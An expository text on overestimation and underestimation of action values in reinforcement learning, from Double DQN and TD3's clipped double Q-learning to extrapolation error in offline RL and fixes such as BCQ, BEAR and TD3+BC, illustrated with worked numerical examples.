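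On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, the median score rose from 93.5% with DQN to 114.7% with Double DQN. In a harder test that started from positions in human games, it rose from 47.5% to 88.4%. A tuned version of Double DQN reached 116.7% on this test, partly because it copied the target network less often, though it also explored less. The change from DQN to Double DQN varied by game, with the score rising from 233% to 617% in Road Runner but falling from 63% to 21% in Centipede.

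Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that Double DQN still overestimated action values in 56 of 57 Atari games. The exception was Montezuma's Revenge, where their agents earned no reward. They then trained two Q-functions that evaluated each other's choices, as in the original Double Q-learning. The two shared most of a network but learned from different batches of data. Compared with Double DQN, this reduced overestimation in 42 games, improved performance in 47, and raised the aggregate score by 31%.

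Making the two Q-functions more independent reduced the estimates further but did not improve play. With entirely separate networks, the agent often underestimated values, and its advantage over Double DQN shrank to 23%. When Nagarajan and colleagues also gave each network its own replay buffer, which they tried on 11 games, the estimates fell again and performance dropped substantially. A likely reason is that each network had less varied data to learn from.

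### The smaller of two critics

In actor-critic methods for continuous actions, the actor learns to output actions that the critic rates highly, so it also tends to choose actions with positive errors, even though these methods don't compute a maximum over all actions. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that this leads to overestimation if the actor's updates are small enough and the critic does not already undervalue the actions that an actor trained on the true values would choose.

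They then measured the bias of DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm, on two simulated robots, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. Over a million training steps, the average estimate for 10,000 states was clearly higher than the average discounted reward from 1,000 episodes of the current policy. Adapting Double DQN helped little, because the actor changes slowly and the current and target networks remain too similar. Using two actors and two critics, as in double Q-learning, reduced the overestimation but did not remove it. The critics shared a replay buffer and learned from each other's estimates, so their errors were not independent.

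Their algorithm, TD3 (twin delayed DDPG), has one actor and two critics. Both critics learn from the same target, which uses the smaller of their two estimates:

$$r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q_i(s', a';\theta_i^-)$$

The action $a'$ comes from a delayed copy of the actor, with a little random noise added so that one narrow peak in the critic's estimates has less effect. TD3 also updates the actor only once for every two updates of the critics. Taking the smaller estimate is called clipped double Q-learning, and it greatly reduced the measured overestimation.

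If two estimates are unbiased, the smaller one is too low on average. The average shortfall is 0.56 if the errors are standard normal and the action is chosen without regard to them. Fujimoto and colleagues consider this far preferable to overestimation, because the actor avoids undervalued actions and so does not reinforce the error. However, the target also uses the smaller estimate for the action the actor does choose. An underestimate can therefore pass backward from state to state, and the compounding formula applies to it with a minus sign.

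An experiment measured how much clipping contributed by replacing only the target rule in TD3. The scores below are average rewards per episode at the end of ten runs of a million steps each, on four simulated robots.

| Target | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller of two critics (TD3) | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| One critic | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
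| Double DQN | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |
| Double Q-learning | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |

Clipping raised the score nearly fivefold on Ant but made little difference on HalfCheetah, where the Double DQN target did best. *ADDQ* (2025) likewise found that two estimators were not enough for continuous control and that clipping greatly improved performance.

### Averages and ensembles

Another approach is to reduce the noise before taking the maximum, as Averaged Q-learning does by averaging several estimates for each action. If the estimates' errors are independent, averaging four of them halves the standard deviation of the noise, which also halves the overestimation for actions with equal true values. Some overestimation remains with any finite number of estimates.

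Maxmin Q-learning instead takes the smallest of several estimates for each action, then takes the maximum of these values over actions. Using more estimates lowers the bias, which can become negative. Ensemble bootstrapped Q-learning extends double Q-learning by having one estimator select the action and the average of the others evaluate it. It therefore shares double Q-learning's tendency to underestimate.

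The next table compares the average bias of four of these rules, assuming independent standard normal errors and two estimates per action for rules that need more than one.

| Rule | Two actions worth 0 | Ten actions worth 0 | Dock (5) and side door (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maximum | +0.56 | +1.54 | +0.05 |
| Maximum of averages | +0.40 | +1.09 | +0.01 |
| Maxmin | −0.10 | +0.67 | −0.54 |
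| Double estimator | 0 | 0 | −0.16 |

No rule is the most accurate in every column. The best choice depends on how many actions there are and how close their values lie, which an agent does not know in advance. (Ensembles also have a separate use, which is to lower estimates deliberately where the data are thin.)

### Large action sets

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, measured the effect of adding actions in a test with one state and a discount factor of 0.95. Every action gave a random reward with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, so the true value of every action was 0. Q-learning's highest estimate, averaged over 1,000 runs, ended at 24.64 with 20 actions and 39.60 with 80. With two tables, averaging reduced the 80-action estimate to 24.64, and Maxmin reduced it to 12.19.

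Double Q-learning ended at −27.37 with 20 actions and −53.48 with 80, which is surprising because independent unbiased estimates would give no bias when all actions are equally good. The bias probably comes partly from how the agent collects data. The agent usually tries the action with the highest combined estimate. If an action's estimate is too high in both tables, the agent tries it again and corrects the error. If the estimate is too high only in the first table, the agent may not try the action, so the action remains the highest-rated in the first table while its estimate in the second is too low.

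Li and colleagues propose a compromise that takes the $K$ actions with the highest values in one table, then uses the other table's highest value among those actions. If $K$ is 1, this is double Q-learning, and a larger $K$ raises the estimate. With 80 actions, a $K$ of 6 gave an estimate of −0.62, very close to the true value. But the best $K$ depended on the number of actions, falling to 3 with 20 actions, and outside such a test the true value needed to tune $K$ is unknown. They also tested the method with neural networks on six small games. In a simplified version of Asterix, it earned at least 53% more reward than the other methods.

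The number of actions grows especially fast when several agents act together. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions. *QSIM* (2026) replaces the maximum over joint actions with a weighted average of the values of the greedy joint action and similar ones, with more weight on those most like it. This average cannot exceed the maximum, but it can fall below the true value if the greedy action really is much better than the similar ones.

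### Whether modern networks still need these corrections

TD3's rule became standard in actor-critic methods, including soft actor-critic (SAC). Later experiments suggest that it can be unnecessary or harmful when something else already stabilises the critic.

Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, compared 64 variants of SAC on 14 simulated tasks, with ten runs per variant. Layer normalisation, a general technique that rescales the signals within each layer of a network, reduced overestimation more than clipped double Q-learning did. In networks that already had such general stabilisers, adding clipping or a similar correction often lowered performance, although overestimation was still associated with poor performance. Layer normalisation worked very well on simulated dogs but poorly on a set of robot-arm tasks.

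In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) also found that, with layer normalisation, averaging two critics' estimates worked better than taking the smaller one. They tested this on a simulated humanoid robot walking on rough terrain. Their method trains a walking policy in 15 minutes on a single graphics processor, using fresh data from thousands of simulated robots.

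Underestimation can also worsen the data an agent collects. Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025), in *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, shrank SAC's actor to as little as 1% of its usual number of weights. The small actors performed worse, their critics gave lower values, and their actions were less varied. A full-sized actor trained on the small actors' data also did worse, which suggests that poor data was a cause. Using the average or maximum of the two critics' estimates, instead of the usual minimum, recovered much of the small actors' lost performance. On one hopping task, small actors trained this way sometimes did better than a full-sized actor trained with the minimum.

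Other recent work still depends on a correction. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *D2 Actor Critic*, found clipping crucial for stable training with critics that predict a distribution of possible returns. Seo and colleagues also used critics of this kind, so that feature alone cannot explain why the two groups' results differ. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) instead discards the largest values in the predicted distribution, and performance dropped substantially without this step. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) drops the second critic and lowers the value estimate by a tunable amount based on how random the returns are. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) uses the smaller of two critics' estimates.

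Most plausibly, clipping helps when the critic's errors are large but leaves mostly underestimation when they are small. These experiments don't test this explanation in isolation, because the algorithms also differ in their networks, tasks and amounts of fresh data.

Neural networks can also overestimate values for a reason unrelated to the maximum. As in the two-state example, an update that raises an estimate can also raise its own target, particularly if the same action is greedy in the next state. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) checked for these conditions in the Atari game Alien, which has 18 actions. In batches of 32 transitions, the greedy next action matched the action just taken far more often than the one or two times expected by chance. Good play often repeats a move over several frames, so the matches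 show that this feedback could occur, but not how much it raises the estimates. A second critic that evaluates the selected action would not remove an error that both critics share.

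## Why do actions missing from the data get inflated values, and why does the policy choose them?

A critic outputs a value for every action, including actions missing from the data. Some of its estimates for those actions are too high and others are too low, and the data contain nothing to correct them. The policy chooses the action with the highest estimated value, which is often one whose estimate is far too high.

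Maximisation bias comes from the same kind of search, but it shrinks with more samples of each action. Extrapolation error, which is a critic's error on states and actions that its training data do not cover, can be much larger, and more data of the same kind may not reduce it at all.

### A close fit and the worst possible choice

Suppose an agent has a single decision to make, which is to pick a number $a$ between −1 and 1. The true value of $a$ is $1 - a^2$, so the best action is 0, worth 1, and the worst are −1 and 1, both worth 0. The data contain many actions spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, each with its exact value. The critic is a straight line, and the line with the smallest average squared error on these data is

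$$\hat{Q}(a) = 1.027 - 0.4a$$

This line is off by at most 0.027 on the data. Its error at any action $a$ is $(a - 0.2)^2 - 0.013$, where 0.2 is the middle of the data, so the error grows with the square of the distance from 0.2.

The line slopes down, so a search for the highest value always goes as far to the left as it can.

| Range of the search | Chosen action | Estimated value | True value |
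|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 (the data) | 0 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| −0.2 to 1 | −0.2 | 1.11 | 0.96 |
| −0.5 to 1 | −0.5 | 1.23 | 0.75 |
| −1 to 1 | −1 | 1.43 | 0.00 |

The search finds the best action when it is limited to the data, but over the whole range it picks one of the two worst, and the critic's estimate for that action is higher than the true value of any action. Every row uses the same critic. An action drawn at random from the whole range would be overestimated by 0.36 on average, so most of the final error of 1.43 comes from the search.

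More samples between 0 and 0.4 would not help, because the line is already the best fit to exact values. A curve with a squared term would fit perfectly, but it differs so little from the line on the data that noisy rewards could easily hide the difference.

### When the guess is too low

The line overestimates the value of every action outside the data only because the true curve bends downward. If the true value were $a^2$, the best-fitting line on the same data would underestimate the value of every action outside the data.

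*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives an example in which the value of a missing action is underestimated. The owner of an engine with low or high mileage can keep it or replace it. The data contained no transitions for replacing a high-mileage engine and forty for each of the other three combinations of mileage and action. Fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly fits a function to Q-learning targets, estimated the value of the missing action at 0, while its true value was 4.31. The estimate stayed at 0 because the fit included a small penalty on large weights and had no data for that action.

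The resulting policy keeps the high-mileage engine, an action with an estimated value of 2.00. This is a small mistake, since the action's true value is 4.08. The low estimate also lowered the targets, so the estimate for keeping a low-mileage engine was 3.45 instead of 5.35.

Overestimates do more damage than underestimates, even if the critic makes both equally often. When the critic overestimates an action, the policy chooses it however bad it is, whereas an action the critic underestimates goes unused, and the loss is the difference between that action and the next best.

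### How a guess gets into the values of familiar actions

In the line example, the trip ends after one action, so the bad guess does not affect the estimates for actions in the data. It can affect them when a trip has several steps, because each target includes the value of the next action. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, trace extrapolation error to targets that use actions the data rarely or never contain in the next state.

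When Q-learning stores its values in a table and trains on a fixed log, it converges to the correct values for a world that differs from the real one. In that world, each action leads to next states as often as it did in the log, and an action missing from the log ends the trip with a reward equal to its initial table entry. If the delivery robot's entry for the untried dock started at 20, the robot learns values as if docking there earned a reward of 20. It therefore overvalues turning left, which leads toward that dock, even though the log has plenty of left turns.

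Fujimoto and colleagues list two further sources of error. If outcomes are random and the log has few examples of an action, the frequencies in the log will differ from the true probabilities. A network also fits common transitions more closely than rare ones, so its estimates may be poor for actions that the policy prefers but the log rarely contains. Giving transitions with those actions more weight helps only if the log contains some.

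When a network estimates the values, changing the estimate for a recorded action also changes the estimates for unrecorded ones. *Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting cycle. The maximum selects an estimate that is too high, the update carries that error into the estimate for a recorded action, and the network's generalisation then raises the estimates for other actions, which the maximum can select in turn.

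Fujimoto and colleagues give a small example that separates this cycle from the bad choice. There are two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, A and B. Taking A in state 0 earns a reward of 1 and leads to state 1. Taking B in state 1 earns nothing and leads back to state 0. The best policy alternates between A and B, and the log contains only these two transitions. The critic estimates an action's value from its recorded examples in similar states. With only one example of each action, it gives A the same value in both states.

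Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the data came from the best policy, and the targets use only recorded actions. The critic then correctly learns values of 5.26 for A in state 0 and 4.74 for B in state 1. But it also assigns 5.26 to A in state 1, where A is missing from the data, earns nothing and leaves the agent in place. Because 5.26 is higher than 4.74, the greedy policy takes A in both states, earning 1 once and then nothing.

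If the targets use the maximum over both actions, as in ordinary Q-learning, the values of the recorded actions also become wrong. The value of A becomes 1 + 0.9 × (the value of A), which settles at 10, and the value of B settles at 9.

### A loop that feeds on its own estimate

The size of the final error depends on how the guess for the unseen action moves when the estimate for the seen action changes. Take a single state with one recorded action that earns 1 and returns to the same state. With a discount factor of 0.99, repeating it forever is worth 100. There is also an unseen action, which ends the trip and earns nothing. Suppose the critic always rates the unseen action 0.5% above the seen one. If $Q$ is the estimate for the seen action, each round of updates replaces it with

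$$Q \leftarrow 1 + 0.99 \times 1.005 \times Q$$

This settles at $1/(1 - 0.99495)$, or about 198, nearly twice the correct value. The policy chooses the unseen action, which has an estimated value of 199 and a true value of 0.

If the targets used only the seen action, its estimate would settle at the correct 100 and the guess for the unseen action would be 100.5. The policy would still choose the wrong action, but the values would look reasonable. Bootstrapping from the unseen action turns an error of 0.5 into one of 98. The error would be only 49.5 if the excess were a fixed 0.5 per round, as in the formula for maximisation bias, but here the excess is a percentage of the estimate and grows with it.

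If the unseen action's estimated value is always 2% above the seen one's, a discount factor of 0.99 gives a multiplier of 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0098, and the estimate keeps growing. Starting from 0, it reaches about 170 after 100 rounds, 13,300 after 500 and 1.75 million after 1,000. The estimate settles only if the multiplier is below 1, which requires an excess below about 1.01%. With a discount factor of 0.9, that limit would be about 11%, so much smaller errors cause unlimited growth when the agent gives more weight to future rewards.

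### Self-excitation in neural networks

Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, found the same mechanism in neural networks and named it self-excitation. Their analysis starts from a measure of how strongly the network ties two inputs together:

$$G(x, x') = \nabla_\theta Q(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta Q(x')$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are state-action pairs, and $\nabla_\theta Q(x)$ contains the rate at which the estimate for $x$ changes with each weight. A small update on $x$ changes the estimate for $x$ in proportion to $G(x,x)$ and the estimate for $x'$ in proportion to $G(x,x')$.

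Suppose the data contain a single pair $x$, and $x^*$ is the next state together with the action that the policy would take there. If the target is above the estimate, an update raises both, and the gap between them widens when

$$\gamma\, G(x^*, x) > G(x, x)$$

In the loop, suppose the critic has one weight $w$ and estimates the seen action's value as $w$ and the unseen action's as $1.02w$. Then $G(x,x)$ is 1, $G(x^*,x)$ is 1.02, and the left side is 1.0098, so the gap between the target and the estimate grows. If the unseen action's estimate is $1.005w$ instead, the left side is 0.99495 and the estimate catches up with the target.

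For a whole dataset, the two sides become matrices with an entry for every two state-action pairs. Yue and colleagues call the largest eigenvalue of the difference between these matrices the Self-Excite Eigenvalue Measure, or SEEM. They prove that training diverges when SEEM is positive, provided that the learning rate is tiny and that the policy's actions and the relative values of $G$ have stopped changing. Both settled in their experiments, though they could not explain why.

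The theory predicted the experimental results well. On tasks from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, the runs with a positive SEEM were the ones whose estimates eventually passed a million. For one run with a two-layer network and plain gradient descent, the theory implied that the inverse of the value estimate would fall in a straight line. Yue and colleagues fitted that line to steps 450 to 500, and it reached zero at step 605, when the network's outputs stopped being valid numbers. With Adam, a more common training method, a three-layer network's estimates grew with the cube of the number of steps, as predicted.

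When the values diverged, the policy's actions moved to the edge of the allowed range, much as the search in the line example ended at −1, and for a similar reason. Far from the data, a standard network is roughly linear in its input, so its most extreme outputs lie at the most extreme actions. Yue and colleagues computed $G$ for a two-layer network with two inputs and found that a small change in the estimate at the point (0.1, 0.2) changed the estimate at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much. With layer normalisation, the effect was largest at the point itself and shrank with distance.

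They then compared ways to limit self-excitation on a simulated two-legged walker, using TD3 without its slowly changing target network. Layer normalisation kept both SEEM and the value estimates low. Weight normalisation helped less. Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) did little. Batch normalisation, which rescales signals using averages over a training batch, worked at first, but then SEEM rose and the estimates oscillated.

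The largest gains came on AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot has to walk through a maze. Diffusion-QL, an offline algorithm that already penalises the policy for departing from the data, had an average score of 29.6 over the last ten checkpoints on six mazes. Adding layer normalisation, and weakening the penalty where that worked better, raised the average to 80.8. The best scores during training were closer, averaging 75.4 for the original algorithm and 87.4 for the new version. Diffusion-QL often found a good policy and then lost it, so the main benefit was stability.

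Yue and colleagues also kept only a random 1% of the transitions in D4RL's datasets for nine walking and running tasks. Values diverged in every algorithm they tried, including those designed to be cautious about unfamiliar actions. Adding layer normalisation raised conservative Q-learning's total score from 50 to 300, where expert play on all nine tasks would score about 900. Layer normalisation made little difference with the full datasets.

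These results show that how the network extrapolates is a cause of divergence, since changing it alone prevented the divergence. The theory doesn't cover the slowly averaged target networks that most algorithms use, or training with fresh data. The values can also be wrong when SEEM is negative. In the loop with an excess of 0.5%, SEEM is negative and the estimate converges, but to 198 instead of 100.

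### Three kinds of fixed data

Fujimoto and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration of extrapolation error in a set of experiments with DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm. The main task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In each experiment, one DDPG agent collected data and a second, starting from its own random weights, learned only from those data.

For the first dataset, the collecting agent trained for a million steps, with a lot of random noise added to its actions to make the data as varied as possible. The second agent then learned from all of the first agent's experience, from its poor early attempts to its final policy.

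In the "concurrent" experiment, the two agents trained at the same time. The first acted in the environment with a smaller, standard amount of noise and put each transition in a replay buffer. Both agents used the same algorithm and drew their training batches from this buffer, so they had the same data at every stage. They differed only in their initial weights and in which agent chose the actions.

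The third dataset came from an expert, a DDPG agent that had finished training. It contained a million transitions of good play.

Fujimoto and colleagues repeated each experiment five times and tested the learners without noise every 5,000 steps. To check the value estimates, they took 100 state-action pairs from the buffer, ran the learner's current policy from each until the episode ended, and added up the discounted rewards.

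| Data | Learner's performance | Learner's value estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Full history of a noisy agent | Clearly below the collecting agent | Highly unstable |
| Buffer shared during training | Far below the collecting agent in every run | Diverging, while the collecting agent's stayed stable |
| Expert play | Failed to learn | Diverging quickly, far above the true values |

Experiments on other simulated robots gave a similar picture.

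The concurrent result is the most surprising, because a shortage of data cannot explain it. The same buffer was good enough for the agent that filled it. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that the two agents' different starting policies were enough to set them apart. When the collecting agent overestimated an action, it tried the action, and the disappointing result went into the buffer. When the learner overestimated a different action, neither agent tried it and the error stayed. (Later "active–passive" experiments took this design further.)

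The failure on expert data occurs because an expert nearly always does the same thing in a given state, so its data cover a very narrow range of actions, like the data between 0 and 0.4. The critic learns the value of good actions but has no examples of bad ones. In these runs, the learner soon moved to actions the expert never took, because it estimated higher values for them.

Poor data can be more useful if they cover more situations. Fujimoto and colleagues also tried two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-joint arm, and DDPG learned both from just 5,000 steps of random actions. A fixed dataset therefore doesn't by itself make learning fail. In tasks this small, random actions reach most of the situations that matter, which they would not do for a hopping robot.

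The experiments don't fully rule out other explanations, because DDPG also suffers from maximisation bias and the instability of the deadly triad. The concurrent experiment doesn't separate these from the effect of missing actions. A more specific test on the expert data used BCQ, an algorithm that keeps its actions close to those in the data, and gradually increased how far the actions could stray. Performance fell and the values became less stable as the limit widened. The dataset stayed the same, so the wider choice of actions must have caused the change.

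Rawat reports a similar failure outside robotics, in a task where a shop sells 30 perishable items over 20 periods and chooses one of ten prices in each period. The data came from 500 episodes of a sensible but imperfect pricing rule. Imitating the rule earned 96.8% of the best possible return, three methods that guard against unfamiliar actions earned about 92%, and fitted Q-iteration earned 24.7%. Rawat blames overestimated values for prices missing from the data. This is probably part of the cause, because 10,000 transitions cannot cover 24,800 combinations of state and price. But fitted Q-iteration still earned only 17% to 27% when the pricing rule was almost entirely random, and Rawat had deliberately left out the target network, so some of the failure may come from unstable training.

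### What a stronger search finds

In DDPG, the critic and the actor change together, which makes it hard to tell whether a failure comes from the critic's value estimates or from the actor's search for high-value actions. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained the two separately. The critic learned from targets that used only actions in the dataset, so high estimates for other actions could not feed back into its training. The policy learned only to imitate the data. Zhou and colleagues then compared several ways of using the same critic to find better actions at test time.

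The imitating policy starts from random noise and turns it into an action in a series of small steps. A search method can push each step in the direction that raises the critic's value fastest. The simplest version computes this direction at the half-finished action, which is still partly noise. The critic was not trained on such actions, so the direction may be wrong.

Across 20 simulated tasks, mostly robot-arm manipulation and puzzles, this method found the actions with the highest estimated values. These actions were also the farthest from any in the dataset, and the method performed poorly. The datasets were large, with 100 million transitions each. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the search was exploiting errors in the critic.

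A second method draws several actions from the imitating policy and takes the one with the highest estimated value. Its actions had estimates nearly as high, but they resembled the data, and it was among the best performers when it drew 16 candidates. The harm therefore comes from searching where the critic is unreliable, not from strong search itself. Zhou and colleagues' method gets most of the benefit with much less computation. It measures the direction at a rough prediction of the finished action, which looks more like the actions the critic was trained on.

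With this better method, pushing harder towards high values greatly improved performance at first in most environments, but pushing too hard made it worse. On some tasks, performance also dropped when the critic was trained on only a half or a quarter of the data, while giving the imitating policy less data made little difference. However, on the easiest of five goal-reaching environments, the simplest method beat the proposed one, so the critic's estimates outside the data are sometimes good enough.

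Mao and colleagues give a reason to expect this close to the data. They prove that when a critic learns from one action, its estimate for a sufficiently similar action moves approximately as it would if that action were in the data too. This requires a small learning rate and smoothly changing values. They also bound how much the estimates for recorded actions can exceed those of a critic whose targets use only recorded actions:

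$$\text{excess} \le \frac{\lambda\,\epsilon\,K\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest distance from a candidate action to the nearest recorded one, $K$ is the steepest slope of the critic's estimates across actions, and $\lambda$ is the share of the next-state value in the target that comes from candidate actions rather than recorded ones. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, $K = 1$, $\lambda = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.99, the excess is at most 9.9. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.25 reduces this limit to about 2.5.

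The bound assumes that the slope $K$ stays fixed during training. In the loop with an excess of 2%, the difference between the two actions' values grows along with the estimates, so the slope grows too and the bound doesn't limit the estimates. The experiments are consistent with this. As Mao and colleagues increased $\lambda$, the learned values rose, and on some tasks they diverged in several of the five runs. Values also rose when the policy could move further from the data. Performance was best at intermediate settings, which let the policy go slightly beyond the recorded actions.

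### How to detect the problem

Training loss can be low even when the values of missing actions are inflated. The line fits its data almost perfectly, and the loop's loss is zero once its estimate settles at 198.

The most direct check is to run the policy and compare the return with the critic's prediction. Fujimoto and colleagues did this by starting from recorded state-action pairs and then following the learned policy, which reveals errors that have reached the recorded actions through the targets. In the line example, where the trip ends after one action, that check would reveal an error of at most 0.027. The comparison would have to start with the action the policy chooses to reveal the error of 1.43.

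This check needs a good simulator or trials of the policy in the real environment, which offline learning is meant to avoid. An easier check is to compare the estimates with the highest value the rewards allow, as in the test for soft divergence. In the loop, this would catch an estimate of 198 but miss an estimate of 90 for an action worth 20.

One can also measure how far the policy's chosen actions are from the nearest recorded ones, as Zhou and colleagues did, without any interaction. If states are continuous, hardly any two records share the same state, so one must first decide which states count as similar. Actions clustered at the edge of the allowed range are a related warning sign, although full throttle is sometimes the right choice. Distance can show where the critic has little support, but not whether its guess is wrong. In the line example, −0.1 is outside the data but worth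 0.99.

It is also possible to train several critics and see where they disagree. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the two critics that many algorithms already have and take half the gap between them as the uncertainty:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\left|Q_1(s,a) - Q_2(s,a)\right|$$

Critics of the same design can make the same mistake, so their disagreement can understate their error. They are expected to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where data are scarce. Suppose we fit one line to the data between 0 and 0.3 and another to the data between 0.1 and 0.4. Half the gap between the lines is 0.02 at $a = 0$ and 0.12 at $a = -1$, so disagreement does rise away from the data. However, both lines are more than 1.3 too high at $a = -1$, which is over ten times half the gap. If we fitted both lines to all the data, they would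 be identical but still wrong there.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how well disagreement among critics measures uncertainty. Using the expert data, they trained an actor solely to choose actions on which the critics agreed. If disagreement were a perfect measure of uncertainty, the actor would have copied the expert. With either 4 or 10 critics, the value estimates became stable, but the actor still strayed from the expert's actions and performed worse than BCQ. Ten critics measured uncertainty better than four but required more computation.

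## How can a policy be kept close to the actions in the data?

If a critic is unreliable for actions missing from the data, one remedy is to keep the policy away from those actions, both when it acts and in the training targets. BCQ and BEAR limit which actions the policy may choose, TD3+BC and ReBRAC penalise it for departing from the recorded ones, and implicit Q-learning never evaluates actions outside the data during training. (Conservative Q-learning and ensembles of critics lower the estimates instead.) With any of these restrictions, the policy may miss a good action that isn't in the data.

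### Choosing among likely actions

Fujimoto and colleagues designed BCQ, short for batch-constrained deep Q-learning, to prevent the failures they had seen with fixed datasets. With a table, the method is ordinary Q-learning with a narrower maximum:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'\,:\,(s',a') \in \mathcal{B}} Q(s',a')$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the log, so the maximum covers only actions that the log contains in the next state. Take the delivery robot whose log had no trips to the dock, and whose table entry for the dock started at 20. The new target ignores that entry and values turning left at 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, so the robot turns right for 4. It no longer believes in a reward of 20, but it also never finds the dock, which would have made turning left worth 5.5.

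Fujimoto and colleagues proved that this version finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions, and that this policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any state in the log. The proof requires an environment without randomness and a log that never breaks off in the middle of a trip.

When states and actions are continuous, hardly any two records share a state, so BCQ trains a generative model to produce actions like those in the data. In each state it draws $n$ candidates from the model, uses another network to shift each one by at most $\Phi$, and takes the candidate with the highest estimated value. This is plain imitation when $n = 1$ and $\Phi = 0$, and it approaches Q-learning as $n$ grows and $\Phi$ widens to the whole action range.

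In the earlier example of the straight-line critic, an unrestricted search chose −1, an action worth 0. If we instead draw ten random candidates from the range of the data, 0 to 0.4, the same critic picks the lowest. The lowest candidate is 0.036 on average, and an action of 0.036 is worth 0.999.

BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the behaviour policy in all of Fujimoto and colleagues' experiments, though plain imitation did better than BCQ on expert data. In one test, an expert took random actions 30% of the time and added noise to the rest. BCQ learned a much better policy than the noisy expert's from 100,000 of its transitions, while imitation did poorly.

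### Matching the support of the data

Copying how often each action occurs can be stricter than necessary. If the older delivery robot went to the side door nine times out of ten, a policy that copies it must do the same, even though the log shows that the dock is better. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2019) restricts only which actions the policy may take. An action is allowed if its probability under the behaviour policy is at least some threshold $\epsilon$. The new robot may go to the dock every time if the threshold is 0.05, but cannot go there at all if it is 0.2.

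They bound how far the learned policy's value can fall below the optimum:

$$\text{shortfall} \le \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, C\,\delta + \frac{L}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\delta$ is the average fitting error for the actions that allowed policies would take, $C$ measures how much more often those policies could visit some states than those states appear in the data, and $L$ is the value lost in one step by ruling actions out. Lowering the threshold reduces $L$ but can raise $C$. At a discount factor of 0.99, the multipliers are 9,900 and 100. The bound is therefore too loose to predict performance, but it shows the trade-off.

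The behaviour policy is usually unknown, so their algorithm, BEAR, compares a few actions sampled from the actor with a few from the data. It measures the difference using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is small when the two sets of samples are similar. The actor maximises the smallest of several critics' estimates while keeping the average discrepancy below 0.05. In simulations, a discrepancy computed from few samples depended mainly on whether the actions fell within the range of the data and much less on their frequencies. *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) objects that the justification for this approximation is largely empirical, and reports unstable training on some narrow datasets.

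When trained on a million transitions from a partly trained policy, BEAR consistently beat BCQ and ordinary TD3, while BCQ often performed about as well as plain imitation. BCQ also did poorly on data from a random policy. Ordinary TD3 often did well on that data, probably because a random policy tries every action equally often, so no action is unfamiliar.

How a method measures closeness may matter less than these results suggest. *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared several measures, including BEAR's, and found that many performed similarly. Well-chosen settings appeared to matter most.

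### Adding an imitation penalty

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a very small change to TD3 was enough to match the best offline methods of the time. Their algorithm, TD3+BC, trains the actor $\pi$ to maximise

$$\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s) - a)^2, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\alpha}{\text{average } |Q|}$$

averaged over the recorded states $s$ and actions $a$. The squared term is the imitation penalty (BC stands for behaviour cloning, another name for imitation). Dividing by the average size of the estimates keeps the balance between the two terms similar from task to task, since Q-values grow with the rewards but the penalty does not. The default for $\alpha$ is 2.5.

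We can apply this objective to the straight-line critic.

| Setting | Chosen action | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only ($\alpha = 0$) | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| $\alpha = 1$ | −0.01 | 1.00 |
| $\alpha = 2.5$ | −0.33 | 0.89 |
| $\alpha = 4$ | −0.65 | 0.58 |
| No penalty | −1.00 | 0.00 |

A small weight on the critic improves on imitation, but here the default setting already does worse than imitation. A critic that slopes steeply enough can always outweigh a penalty, but it can't override a hard limit on the candidate actions. On the benchmark tasks, Fujimoto and Gu found almost no difference between settings of 2 and 3, while performance fell on some tasks at 1 or 4.

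TD3+BC was tested on D4RL, a benchmark released in 2020. Its best-known tasks use simulated walking and running robots, with data from random, half-trained and expert policies. Other tasks include AntMaze and Adroit, where a robot hand handles a pen, door or hammer. D4RL scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert policy gets 100.

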